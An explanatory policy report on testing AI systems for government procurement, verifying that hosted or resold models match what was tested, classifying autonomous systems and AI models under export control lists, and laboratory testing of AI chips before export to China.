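Military and intelligence agencies can't rely on public benchmarks for most of their work. No public test measures how well a model summarises secret reports, and an agency can't post such reports online for developers to test their models on. In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose test software and benchmarks for a project called MYSTIC DEPOT. The aim was "rigorous, reproducible, vendor-agnostic assessment of any AI system against government-defined criteria", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’*.

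The request covers most of the choices that affect a score. One piece of software would connect to every model, run the same tasks, grade the answers and write the report, so a vendor couldn't use its own harness. The software would also test the model with hostile prompts, simulate a poor or broken network connection, and keep testing after the purchase. Agencies want to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, which commercial benchmarks seldom do. The model's own score hardly matters if analysts catch no more errors with the model than without it.

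Bidders for the benchmark work had to explain how they would turn a mission into measurable tasks, set scoring rules and prevent gaming. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* adds that they had to set baselines with open models. This is sensible because the government can keep an unchanged copy of an open model and rerun it years later, when a higher score would show that the test had changed.

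The request also asked for software that works on networks with no outside connection. This isolation protects the test questions as well as the secrets. A developer could in principle record the questions a tester sends to a model on its servers and train the next version on them, but it never sees questions sent to a model on a closed government network.

A test can favor some vendors even when every model is tested with the same software. The company that builds the harness might also sell AI models, or depend on a company that does, and a harness tuned on one developer's models can put others at a disadvantage. The agencies could reduce this risk by barring the company that wins the harness contract from selling them models, and by letting each vendor inspect the harness, but not the questions, before its model is tested. A vendor that thinks the harness is unfair could then object before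 it sees its score.

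## Whether the delivered system is the one that was tested

Even a fair test score applies only to the version and configuration that the tester used. For a chatbot, the configuration includes the model, the vendor's standing instructions, the documents the model can search, and settings such as reasoning effort. For a drone, it includes the camera and the processor as well as the model. A buyer who relies on the score needs some evidence that the delivered product matches the tested one.

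### How a product can differ from the tested version

A vendor that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace the model overnight without changing the web page the city's staff see. The new model may be better on average but still give worse answers about permits.

A company that hosts a model can also save money by running a cheaper one under the same name, compressing the advertised one, or lowering its reasoning effort. The usual compression method, quantization, stores each of the model's numbers with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory.

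A drone maker that runs short of parts might fit a different camera. The vision model was trained on images from the original camera, so the hit rate could fall even though the software hasn't changed.

A vendor can also prepare a special version for the test, much as Meta entered a chat version of Llama 4 on LMArena that differed from the one it released. A drone maker might pick its best units for a trial. The buyer can guard against this by choosing units at random from the production batch. Random selection also matters when laboratories test AI chips before export. If one drone in ten has the cheaper camera, a buyer who opens 22 at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one, and can still use the drones afterward.

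### Comparing two sets of answers

A customer using a model online sees only its answers. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, because a host can instruct it to give another name, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed. Comparing single answers doesn't work either, because the same model often words its answer differently each time.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two whole sets of answers to the same prompts. One set comes from a trusted copy of the model and the other from the service under test. For every pair of answers, they count the positions at which the two have the same word or word fragment. They then calculate a distance:

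distance = average match within the trusted set + average match within the tested set − 2 × average match between the sets

Suppose a prompt asks for one word, and the trusted model answers "open" 80% of the time and "closed" 20% of the time, so two of its answers match 68% of the time. The service under test gives each word half the time, so two of its answers match 50% of the time. An answer from the trusted model and an answer from the service also match 50% of the time. The distance is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.18. For two copies of the same model, it would be about zero.

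To allow for chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the original, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time across the changes tried. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but detected some swaps within Meta's Llama family only about three-quarters of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that hosted Llama models in 2024, at less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the model Meta had published. Liang co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclosed this connection and published their code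 and data.

Cai and colleagues got much weaker results from the same kind of test. It detected compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but when the host used the compressed version for only a fifth of the requests, the test did no better than chance. A buyer should therefore try a test on a known substitute before trusting a passing result.

Compression that is hard to detect may also do little harm to performance. The compressed version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on MMLU, compared with 78.2% for the original. But compression lowered the smaller Llama 3 8B's score on a mathematics test from 20.4% to 15.2%, so the buyer has to test the delivered system on the task it needs the system for.

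### What resellers deliver

Many customers reach a model through a reseller, which passes their requests on to the developer or another host. Resellers may charge less, or serve countries where the developer doesn't sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. The researchers tested eight models from each of three resellers, and 11 of the 24 services failed an identity test. Two services sold as GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In trials on known models, the test wrongly flagged 3% of genuine services and missed 5% of substitutes, so false alarms would explain perhaps one of the 11 failures.

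Some services passed the identity test but performed poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, although the test identified the right model every time. The cause is unknown but could be a changed setting. A buyer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the problem.

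*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The researchers chose 25 questions per model that the real model usually got right and cheaper models often missed, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price gave answers that differed significantly from the official service's for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few resellers, a gap that large would arise about 7% of the time even if price made no difference, so a low price is a reason to test a reseller but not proof of cheating. When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 results changed from a significant difference to no significant difference, or the reverse.

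The same study found that five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more units of input text than the official service did for identical requests. The resellers may have added hidden instructions, which would change the configuration, or inflated the count, and the customer can't tell which from the bill.

### How many requests a check needs

Simple questions can be enough to tell models apart. Different models tend to give different answers when asked for a random number or colour, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses these tendencies as a fingerprint. The audit asks five such questions 50 times each and costs between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models priced. Collecting trusted answers for comparison takes another 5,000 requests, but the tester can reuse those answers.

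A host that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests is harder to catch. Suppose it sends one request in ten to the cheap model, and half of that model's answers are ones the real model would never give. Each request then has a 5% chance of exposing the host, so 59 requests give a 95% chance of at least one such answer. Halving the cheap model's share roughly doubles the number of requests needed. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, found this pattern among commercial models. For a typical pair, reliably distinguishing honest from dishonest service took about 8 requests when the host substituted the model on 40% of requests, and 64 when it did so on 5%. If two models give similar answers, halving the share can quadruple the number of requests needed.

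| Study | Requests per check | What the host changed | How often the test worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | Compressed or watermarked the model | 77% (median) |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | Used another model for every request | Over 99% of verdicts correct, for four models |
| *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* | 80 | Used another model for 30% of requests | 85%, excluding pairs too similar to separate |
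| Wu and colleagues | 125 | Used a cheaper model for 25% of requests | 4% to 100%, depending on the two models |

The 4% figure is for replacing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6 Luna, so a host that substitutes a close relative of the advertised model can often escape detection. All the figures in the table depend on which models the researchers included.

A positive result shows that something differs, but not what. When Miao and colleagues added a neutral persona or a long irrelevant text to the instructions of a genuine GPT-6 Sol, their test flagged the model every time. A negative result does little to rule out a determined cheat, because a host that recognises test questions can send them to the real model. Requests for random numbers are easy to recognise. A city could make its test questions harder to spot by mixing them with residents' real ones.

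### Checking that the customer gets the reasoning it paid for

*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a check on reasoning effort that needs no trusted copy. The tester sends each puzzle twice in random order, once at the paid effort and once at low effort. If the reseller runs both at low effort, either answer is equally likely to be the better one. If the paid answer is consistently better, the reseller must be treating the two requests differently. The paid answer would be better seven times in a row by luck less than 1% of the time, and seven pairs were enough to show a difference for several models.

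Six of the seven resellers tested failed at least one audit, and 20 of the 89 audits failed. In 11 of those 20, the reseller seemed to be giving more reasoning than the customer had asked for, which raises the bill when the customer pays by usage. The method worked on only 20 of 27 models. It couldn't audit GPT-6 Astra because the model did about as well on the method's puzzles at low effort as at high effort. An audit of Claude Fable 5.2 would have cost more than $10.

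### Moonshot's checks on its own distributors

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so any company can host them. It found that the same model performed differently from host to host, and released a test, K2 Vendor Verifier, to help customers choose a host based on "performance, not just cost and speed" (*K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, 2025).

The test checks tool calls, the structured commands with which a model runs a search or another program. It sends Moonshot's prompts to a host and compares the calls with those from Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. One measure is the share of calls in the correct format. Another, the F1 score, measures whether the hosted model makes calls on the same prompts. If the official model makes a call on 100 prompts and the hosted one on 80, of which 72 are the same, then 90% of the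 host's calls are right and it makes 72% of those it should. F1 combines the two:

2 × 0.90 × 0.72 / (0.90 + 0.72) = 0.80

Both the number of calls and their format need to be checked. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports that in November 2025 Moonshot's service made 1,958 calls and the host Fireworks made 1,703, all in the correct format. Checking only the format would have missed that Fireworks made 13% fewer calls.

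Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the odd scores that users reported to wrong settings, such as the one that controls how random the answers are. Moonshot now enforces the right values on its own service and checks them on other services before running any benchmark. Its newer tests add long mathematics problems, which can expose compression that short questions miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two large servers.

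A hosted model's results can differ from its maker's through no fault of the host. A developer running Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for hosting models, got results very different from Moonshot's. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends using copies of the model with updated chat templates, the files that arrange a conversation into the form the model expects. Moonshot has since begun giving hosts early access to new models so they can find such faults before customers do.

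Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, so it gains when they score badly. Publishing most of the tests reduces this conflict of interest, because a host can rerun them and dispute its score. But publishing them also lets a dishonest host recognise the prompts, so the checks are better at finding mistakes than fraud.

### Version names, hashes and retests

The easiest way for a vendor to cooperate is to provide a version identifier. A contract can require the vendor to give each release a fixed name that covers the model, its instructions and its settings, and to attach that name to every answer. This helps an honest vendor avoid accidental changes, but it doesn't stop a dishonest one from attaching the old name to a new model.

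A cryptographic hash is harder to fake. It is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different string. Army testers could record the hash of the drone's software and vision model on the day of the trial, and an inspector could recalculate it from a delivered drone. A match shows that the files are the same, but not that the drone is running them or that its camera is the same. Customers of an online service can't read the files at all, and the host could send the correct hash while running something else.

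When a version changes, the buyer can retest the system. The city could ask the old and new chatbots the same 300 permit questions and count only those that one got right and the other got wrong. If the new version got 15 of 20 such questions wrong, chance alone would produce a result that bad only about 2% of the time. The overlap period in GSA's contract clause would allow this comparison, and a city without one can save the old version's answers. Drones are much more expensive to retest. If a maker issued an update every week and each release had to pass the 22-flight test, testing would use up 1,144 drones a year, so the buyer would have to replay recorded footage through most releases and fly only the major ones.

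The buyer also needs regular checks, because retesting after a notice misses updates the vendor doesn't announce. Daily checks of a chatbot, at five cents each, would cost about $18 a year. With a 5% false-alarm rate, they would raise about 18 false alarms. Repeating each flagged check before complaining would reduce the false alarms to about one, if the errors are independent.

### Hardware attestation

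Attestation is meant to prove which model a remote computer is running. Some recent processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that even the computer's owner can't secretly alter. The system hashes the software and model loaded there and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one recorded during testing.

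Cai and colleagues measured how much attestation reduced the output of a small Llama model running on one Nvidia chip. Total output fell by about 3% when the computer handled 64 requests at once, and by 15% when it handled one. A busy host could probably accept a 3% loss, but the loss might be different for a large model spread over many chips.

The host has to agree to all this, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. Someone also has to supply the correct hash. Cai and colleagues argue that this requires open-source hosting software and a way to distribute or verify model hashes. A vendor that keeps its model secret could let an independent tester record the hash during the test. Customers could then confirm, without seeing the model, that nothing had changed.

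Attestation covers only what runs inside the sealed area. A reseller between the customer and the host could still add instructions to a request or edit the answer, unless the customer's encrypted connection ends inside that area. Attestation could also confirm that a drone runs exactly the software that passed its trial, even if its camera is cheaper than the one used in the trial.

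## How export licensing authorities classify AI systems

American export officials decide what a product is, and whether it needs a licence, mainly from documents that the exporter supplies. A buyer can test a drone and then check that the delivered one matches the one tested, but American export rules require neither step.

### From a description to a licence

The United States has two main control lists. The State Department keeps the US Munitions List, which covers weapons and other military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use items and some less sensitive military ones. An exporter describes what its product is and does, then looks for an entry that fits. Companies may classify most products themselves, so in many cases no official checks the classification.

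An exporter that doesn't know which list applies can send the State Department a commodity jurisdiction request. If it knows that the item belongs on the Commerce list but not which entry covers it, it can ask BIS to classify the item. It then applies for a licence if the entry, destination and customer require one. Under BIS's *Part 748*, even a written opinion that BIS is likely to grant a licence does not oblige it to do so.

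A classification request to BIS can cover up to six items. The company attaches "descriptive literature, brochures, precise technical specifications or papers", recommends a classification, and justifies it using the technical limits in the list entry. An official then checks the recommendation against the documents the company chose.

Sales brochures count as evidence, but they can't replace the specifications. According to BIS guidance, "Sales literature is often prepared for reasons other than a classification." An older rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) required companies that wanted to export computers to certain countries to attach brochures "to corroborate the data supplied". This check is weak if the company can pick a brochure that makes modest claims, so an official should also look at what the company tells customers on its website.

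According to eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*, the State Department considers an item's form, function and performance, along with its design history, specifications and brochures. It consults the Defense and Commerce departments, whose engineers may know the technology well enough to spot an implausible answer. Applicants should get a preliminary response within ten working days and can ask for faster handling if there is no ruling after 45 days.

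A 2019 version of the State Department's *Instructions for Preparing and Submitting Form DS-4076* lists what the applicant has to tell these engineers. For software, the applicant describes the programming language, the intended purpose, any open-source code, and any direct or indirect link to a defence system. The applicant also reports military sales from the past five years and attaches a flowchart of the software. The form does not require an error rate or a description of the training data. A flowchart of the brochure drone's software might show a camera, a box marked "neural network" and a steering command, and an official would learn almost nothing from it about how well the drone finds trucks.

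Neither procedure requires a sample, a test or an independent test report. Applicants to the State Department certify that their answers are accurate and complete. About 300 people a year fill in the form, and each takes about four hours, according to PolicyRisk's *Is Your Product Export-Ready?*. Testing every product would cost far more and would be wasteful for most, since products such as machine guns can be classified without it. The lack of required testing matters when a product's classification depends on what its software does.

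### Entries that depend on autonomy

A few entries on the US Munitions List depend on autonomous behaviour. One covers large uncrewed vessels and is quoted in a State Department fact sheet (2025). The State Department's 2016 *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* clarified another, on "threat-adaptive autonomous flight control systems". The aircraft category also covers swarming controls, and the firearms category in eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* covers guns with automatic tracking or firing. None of these entries includes a test, but a tester could design one for each.

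| Item | What puts it on the list | How a tester could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Untethered uncrewed vessels over 3,000 lb | "Designed to operate without human interaction" for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles | Weigh the vessel, then run it with every link off |
| Swarming controls for uncrewed aircraft | The aircraft interact to avoid collisions and stay together or, if armed, coordinate their targeting | Cut the link to the ground, hold one aircraft back and see whether the others adjust |
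| Threat-adaptive flight controls | The aircraft changes its path to reduce danger from an enemy, without the pilot's input | Switch on a radar in a place the vendor doesn't know, with the link cut |
| Certain firearms | A design that integrates fire control, automatic tracking or automatic firing | Move a target and see whether the gun follows it or fires by itself |

The swarming test has to hold one aircraft back because a hundred drones can fly in formation without interacting. In many light shows, each drone follows its own stored route, and if one falls behind, the others carry on.

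The vessel entry is the easiest to measure because it sets numerical limits. But it applies to a vessel's design rather than its performance, so a vessel that breaks down after ten hours in every trial may still be controlled. A maker could also try to get below the limit by programming the vessel to surface every 20 hours and wait for an operator's approval. If the customer can delete that instruction in a minute, an official should ignore it. The entry also covered civilian products, and in August 2025 the State Department exempted some of these vessels that it judged highly suitable for research and certain commercial work (Federal Register, 2025). According to CM Trade Law, a further rule narrowed the controls on certain underwater vehicles from 19 October 2026, so exporters need the amended text.

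Most entries ignore autonomy. The Federal Register (2025) calls the type of control "irrelevant" for military ground vehicles. The UK Government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) defines an uncrewed aircraft as one that can take off, fly and navigate with nobody on board, which covers both autonomous and remotely piloted drones. However, its definition of a robot excludes arms that a person can operate only by hand or remotely. An exporter could therefore gain by describing an autonomous robot arm as remotely operated, the opposite of what a company with hidden operators tells its customers.

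The drone in the brochure is easy to classify if it carries a warhead. The US Munitions List includes armed uncrewed aircraft and sets no minimum hit rate, so the drone would be on the list whether it hit trucks 90% of the time or 30%, and whether software or a pilot chose the targets.

An armed drone is harder to classify if the maker removes the warhead and sells the rest as a survey drone. Officials would then have to decide whether it is still a military aircraft, and its design history and past military sales could matter more than what it can do in flight. If it falls under the Commerce Control List, its classification depends mainly on how long it can fly. In January 2026, BIS's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* eased controls on commercial drones with a maximum endurance of less than one hour.

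Flight endurance is a poor measure of how dangerous a drone's software is, but an official can check it with a stopwatch, while checking autonomy requires a field test with a jammer and a truck that is moved. A drone that flies for 50 minutes and finds and follows vehicles by itself could therefore face lighter controls than one that flies for 70 minutes but only follows a stored route, unless a separate control-list entry covers the first drone's software.

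### "Specially designed" software and "required" technology

A company can also export the drone's software without the drone. According to Kolja Brockmann's 2026 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), control lists cover software that an entry names and software that a company has "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. They also cover technology, meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, but only if it is "required". The UK list limits "required" technology to the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

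These tests suit machinery. If an engine is on the list because of its thrust, and a special blade coating makes that thrust possible, the recipe for the coating is required technology, but the drawing of the fuel cap is not.

A general-purpose vision model is more like the steel in the engine. It may be essential to the drone, but it also works in a parking app, and nobody designed it for either. SIPRI suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of an AI system's development. For the drone, that would probably lead to these answers:

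| What the company sends abroad | Would controls apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The learning algorithm | Almost certainly not | It can train any kind of model and is usually public |
| A million street photographs | Probably not | They suit almost any vision product |
| 20,000 pictures of military trucks, labelled with the best point to hit | Possibly | The labels show what the pictures are for |
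| A general vision model | Probably not | It has many civilian uses |
| The same model after training to steer the drone into trucks | Probably | The company modified it for a weapon |

Many arms makers label their own data or order a custom dataset, which makes the data's purpose easier to establish. A company that buys a general model and a general set of vehicle pictures leaves much less evidence of their intended use.

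The test for "required" technology is also open to dispute. The entry for armed drones sets no performance level for recognising trucks, so an exporter can argue that its training images aren't responsible for any controlled performance. An official could reply that finding and striking a target is a controlled function. SIPRI notes that states already differ on what counts as specially designed, so two governments could give the same company different answers.

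Lawyers also disagree about whether the lists cover training data. Sanders (2024), in *Australia's defense export control regime and critical technologies*, writes that the data used to train a machine is not regulated in any way. According to SIPRI's paper, technical data could conceivably include it. The UK definition of technology supports SIPRI's view, since it gives algorithms, tables and source code as examples and is explicitly not exhaustive. This gives a company little guidance on whether it can email a folder of training images.

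Under American rules, software is not "specially designed" if it has the same function, performance and form as software in an unlisted product that someone already makes. If the changes in form or fit are small, the company can ask for a ruling, but BIS needs the agreement of the State and Defense departments to release the item. For software, form means the design, logic flow and algorithms. Training a vision model on military trucks changes its parameters but none of these. The ruling would therefore depend on whether the model's function and performance had changed, which is hard to judge without a test.

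Export rules generally exempt software and information in the public domain, so publishing a model removes most of the remaining control over it. An arms maker anywhere can download an open vision model and train it for military use itself.

### Catch-all controls and exports that nobody sees

Governments also use catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted items because of who will use them or what they will be used for. Under the international standards that SIPRI describes, these controls cover items meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the missiles that deliver them, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that American law goes further and includes a list of named foreign companies and other organisations.

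A catch-all is often the only control that could apply to a general vision model. The authority then has to check the customer's claims about how it will use the model instead of the vendor's claims about what the model can do. If a customer says it wants the model to count cattle, an official can check whether it owns any cattle and whether it has also bought detonators, without knowing how accurate the model is. But under the international standard, a drone maker in a country that is not under embargo could buy the same model for an attack drone without a licence.

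Enforcement is difficult because the export usually leaves no physical trace. A vision model with 300 million parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 600 megabytes. An employee could send it abroad in 48 seconds over an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits per second, without it passing through customs. In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office can also count as an export.

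Authorities therefore depend on audits that use digital forensics, and on companies' records of who has access to what. An auditor might find the upload in a server log. A cryptographic hash could show that a file on a customer's computer is the vendor's model, but only if the customer hasn't compressed it or trained it further. Many violations may be unintentional. SIPRI points out that some companies and researchers don't realise they are exporters.

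### The American control on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control advanced models directly. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created an export control entry for the unpublished weights of certain closed models. Weights are a model's parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model.

The limit was 10²⁶ computing operations during training. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of words or word fragments in the training data, then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion fragments of text needs about

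6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁶

operations, just over the limit. A developer can work this out from its own records, and an auditor could compare the result with the bill for computing. But the number measures the effort that went into the model, and a developer with better methods can get a more capable model from less.

The rule partly allowed for this. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it exempted open models and closed models less powerful than the best open one, even those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer could ask BIS to confirm that its model fell below the resulting limit, which depended on an "average of widely used benchmarks". The choice of benchmarks could have decided whether a model was exempt. An American developer that wanted an exemption would have preferred public exams, because an open model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro looks stronger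 on them than on private tests.

BIS never had to settle the point. In May 2025, around the compliance date, the head of the agency told his officers not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The rule remained in the regulations. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The repeal removed the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

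The United States therefore has no list entry specifically for the weights of advanced models. Other entries could still cover weights trained for a listed weapon, and catch-all controls could cover an export to a prohibited user. Otherwise, the government mostly controls the computing power that the models need. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

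A future administration that tried to license model weights again might face a constitutional challenge. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

### Claims that a product can do less

An exporter that wants lighter controls may claim that its product lacks a dangerous ability. Such a claim can be true and still mislead, as a recent example from outside licensing shows. In October 2026 Moonshot said that it had removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking.

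The claim also applies only to the model as released. Moonshot published the weights in November, so anyone with enough computing power can train the model on the missing material. To measure how much protection the removal gives, a tester would have to do that training and record how much time and money it took to get back to 90%.

Showing that a product can't do something is harder than showing that it can. One successful attack proves that a model can carry it out, but a failure may only mean that the tester wrote poor prompts or gave up early. An exporter testing its own product has an incentive to do both. By the zero-failure formula, 59 attempts without a success show with 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than 5% of the time with that tester's methods. That may not be reassuring, because an attacker with a 5% chance on each independent try has a 99% chance of at least one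 success in 100 tries.

A drone maker may say that the export version has no target recognition. If the software is still on board but turned off in the settings, the customer may be able to turn it on again. If the maker has deleted it, the customer can install an open model if the drone's processor can still run one. Officials had a similar worry about FLIR's heat-sensing chip, so its protection against tampering mattered. A licensing officer could give the export version to a few capable engineers for a week and see what they can add to it. The drone's computer and camera would often be a better basis for the decision than the software installed on the day of export.

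### Whether lists should set capability limits

SIPRI proposes adding entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical limits that would make training data and models easier to classify. It also suggests that governments publish how they interpret "required" and "specially designed", and state which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons. A clear entry would help honest exporters most, since they now have to guess how to classify their systems. Facial recognition is a good candidate because testers can measure its accuracy. NIST already runs developers' software on unreleased photographs, so an entry could refer to an error rate on such a test.

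The main objection is that such limits go out of date. Sanders gives the example of an AI system for recognising pastries that developers adapted within 12 months to detect cancer cells. A classification based on its original capability would have been out of date within a year. Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective anyway, because foreign developers can build their own software and much of the underlying code is open, and that any new controls should be narrow.

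Control list entries based on benchmark scores go out of date even faster than those based on uses. An entry written in October 2025 for AI agents that score above 20% on the Remote Labor Index would have covered no agents at the time. By November 2026 it would have covered at least three, all general products that companies use for ordinary office work. Governments seldom revise lists that quickly. BIS took 18 months to remove an entry that it had already stopped enforcing.

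This argument is strong against putting benchmark scores in a control list, but weaker against entries that describe a function. An entry for vessels that run for 24 hours without human interaction will mean the same thing in ten years. A government could write a similar entry for software that, with no command after launch, finds a vehicle and steers a drone into it. Testers could check for that capability by cutting the drone's link to its operator and moving the vehicle. But a farmer's drone that finds a stray cow and flies up to it uses nearly the same software, so the entry would have to depend on something the farmer doesn't need, such as a release mechanism for a warhead.

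## Laboratory testing of AI chips before export

American officials usually classify a product from the exporter's documents, but for some AI chips they also require an outside laboratory to check the exporter's figures. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began case-by-case review of applications to export Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips to China and Macau, which it had previously presumed it would refuse. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this review to exporters that commit to having a laboratory in the United States test every shipment.

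The chips must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. This keeps companies from re-engineering chips to fit under the limits, as Nvidia and AMD did with some products after the US government first restricted AI chips in 2022.

### Total processing performance

Under the rule, a chip's total processing performance (TPP) must be below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory, must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

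TPP measures how fast a chip can do the arithmetic that AI models need, which mostly consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. If M is the greatest number of these steps the chip could perform each second, in trillions, and L is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies, then:

TPP = 2 × M × L

The formula includes the factor of 2 because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. A tester can therefore multiply the data sheet's operations per second by L. If a chip handles numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts.

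The H200 can perform 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same at that precision. Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion for 16-bit numbers, with a note that this assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero. The export rules don't count the extra speed from sparsity. Anyone who missed the note would calculate a TPP of 31,664 and conclude that the H200 was far over the limit.

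AMD lists 1,307.4 trillion 16-bit operations for the MI325X, which gives a TPP of about 20,918. In *BIS Reverses Course*, the data-centre services company Introl used a rounded 1,300 trillion and got 20,800. The chip is under the limit on either figure, but by only 0.4% on AMD's.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 trillion | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s |
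| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 trillion | 20,918 | 6,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia B200 (newer, not allowed) | About 2,250 trillion | About 36,000 | About 8,000 GB/s |
| Limit in the rule | | 21,000 | 6,500 GB/s |

BIS probably set the limits with these products in mind. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher thought so too, calling the rule "relatively narrowly tailored" in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026).

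The bandwidth limit makes up for a weakness in TPP, which doesn't account for memory speed. Nvidia's H20, an earlier chip designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of only about 2,400. But its memory is about five-sixths as fast as the H200's, which makes it good at running a trained chatbot.

### What the laboratory checks

The exporter first lists the chip's specifications in its licence application and explains any change since the chip's launch. BIS can approve the application on a promise of later testing. The officials who grant the licence may therefore have only the exporter's documents, as in ordinary classification, and the laboratory's result determines only whether a particular shipment can leave.

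Every shipment has to go through the laboratory, which can test a representative sample instead of every chip. The laboratory chooses the sample, so the exporter can't hand over a few well-chosen units. The rule doesn't set a sample size. Suppose 100 chips in a shipment of 10,000 were secretly more powerful than the rest. A random sample of 59 would have about a 45% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 299.

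The laboratory must confirm that four figures are no higher than the application states: TPP, memory bandwidth, the capacity of the memory packaged with the chip, and the speed of the chip's connections to other hardware. The application must also give the chip's peak power consumption, but the rule doesn't list it among the figures to confirm.

A speed test alone can't confirm the TPP, because real programs run below a chip's theoretical peak. A reading of 800 trillion operations per second shows only that an H200 can do at least that many. To find the peak, the laboratory has to establish how many of the chip's computing units are switched on and how fast their clock can run. The MI325X has 304 units, each performing 2,048 16-bit operations per clock cycle, at up to 2,100 million cycles per second. Multiplying these gives AMD's figure of 1,307.4 trillion operations per second. At 2,109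 million cycles per second, the chip would be over the limit.

In announcing the rule, BIS said the test verifies a product's "performance and security". But none of the four figures concerns security, so a chip with a hidden back door could match them all.

### Who chooses the laboratory

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. The laboratory may not own a stake in any party involved in the sale, or gain from the export except through its testing fee.

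The exporter chooses the laboratory and presumably pays it, although the rule doesn't specify who pays. A laboratory that fails a shipment of Nvidia chips therefore risks losing Nvidia's business, the same conflict of interest that auditors have when their clients pay them. The laboratory gives its certificate to the exporter, which must send it to BIS before the chips leave. The rule doesn't expressly require anyone to report a failed test, so an exporter could try a second laboratory without telling BIS about the first result.

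BIS can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason", and the laboratory's clients then lose the favourable review until they choose another laboratory. This gives laboratories a good reason not to sign careless certificates, but BIS has to find out about them first. The rule requires laboratories to have expertise but not accreditation, and it doesn't describe any check on a laboratory before it starts work.

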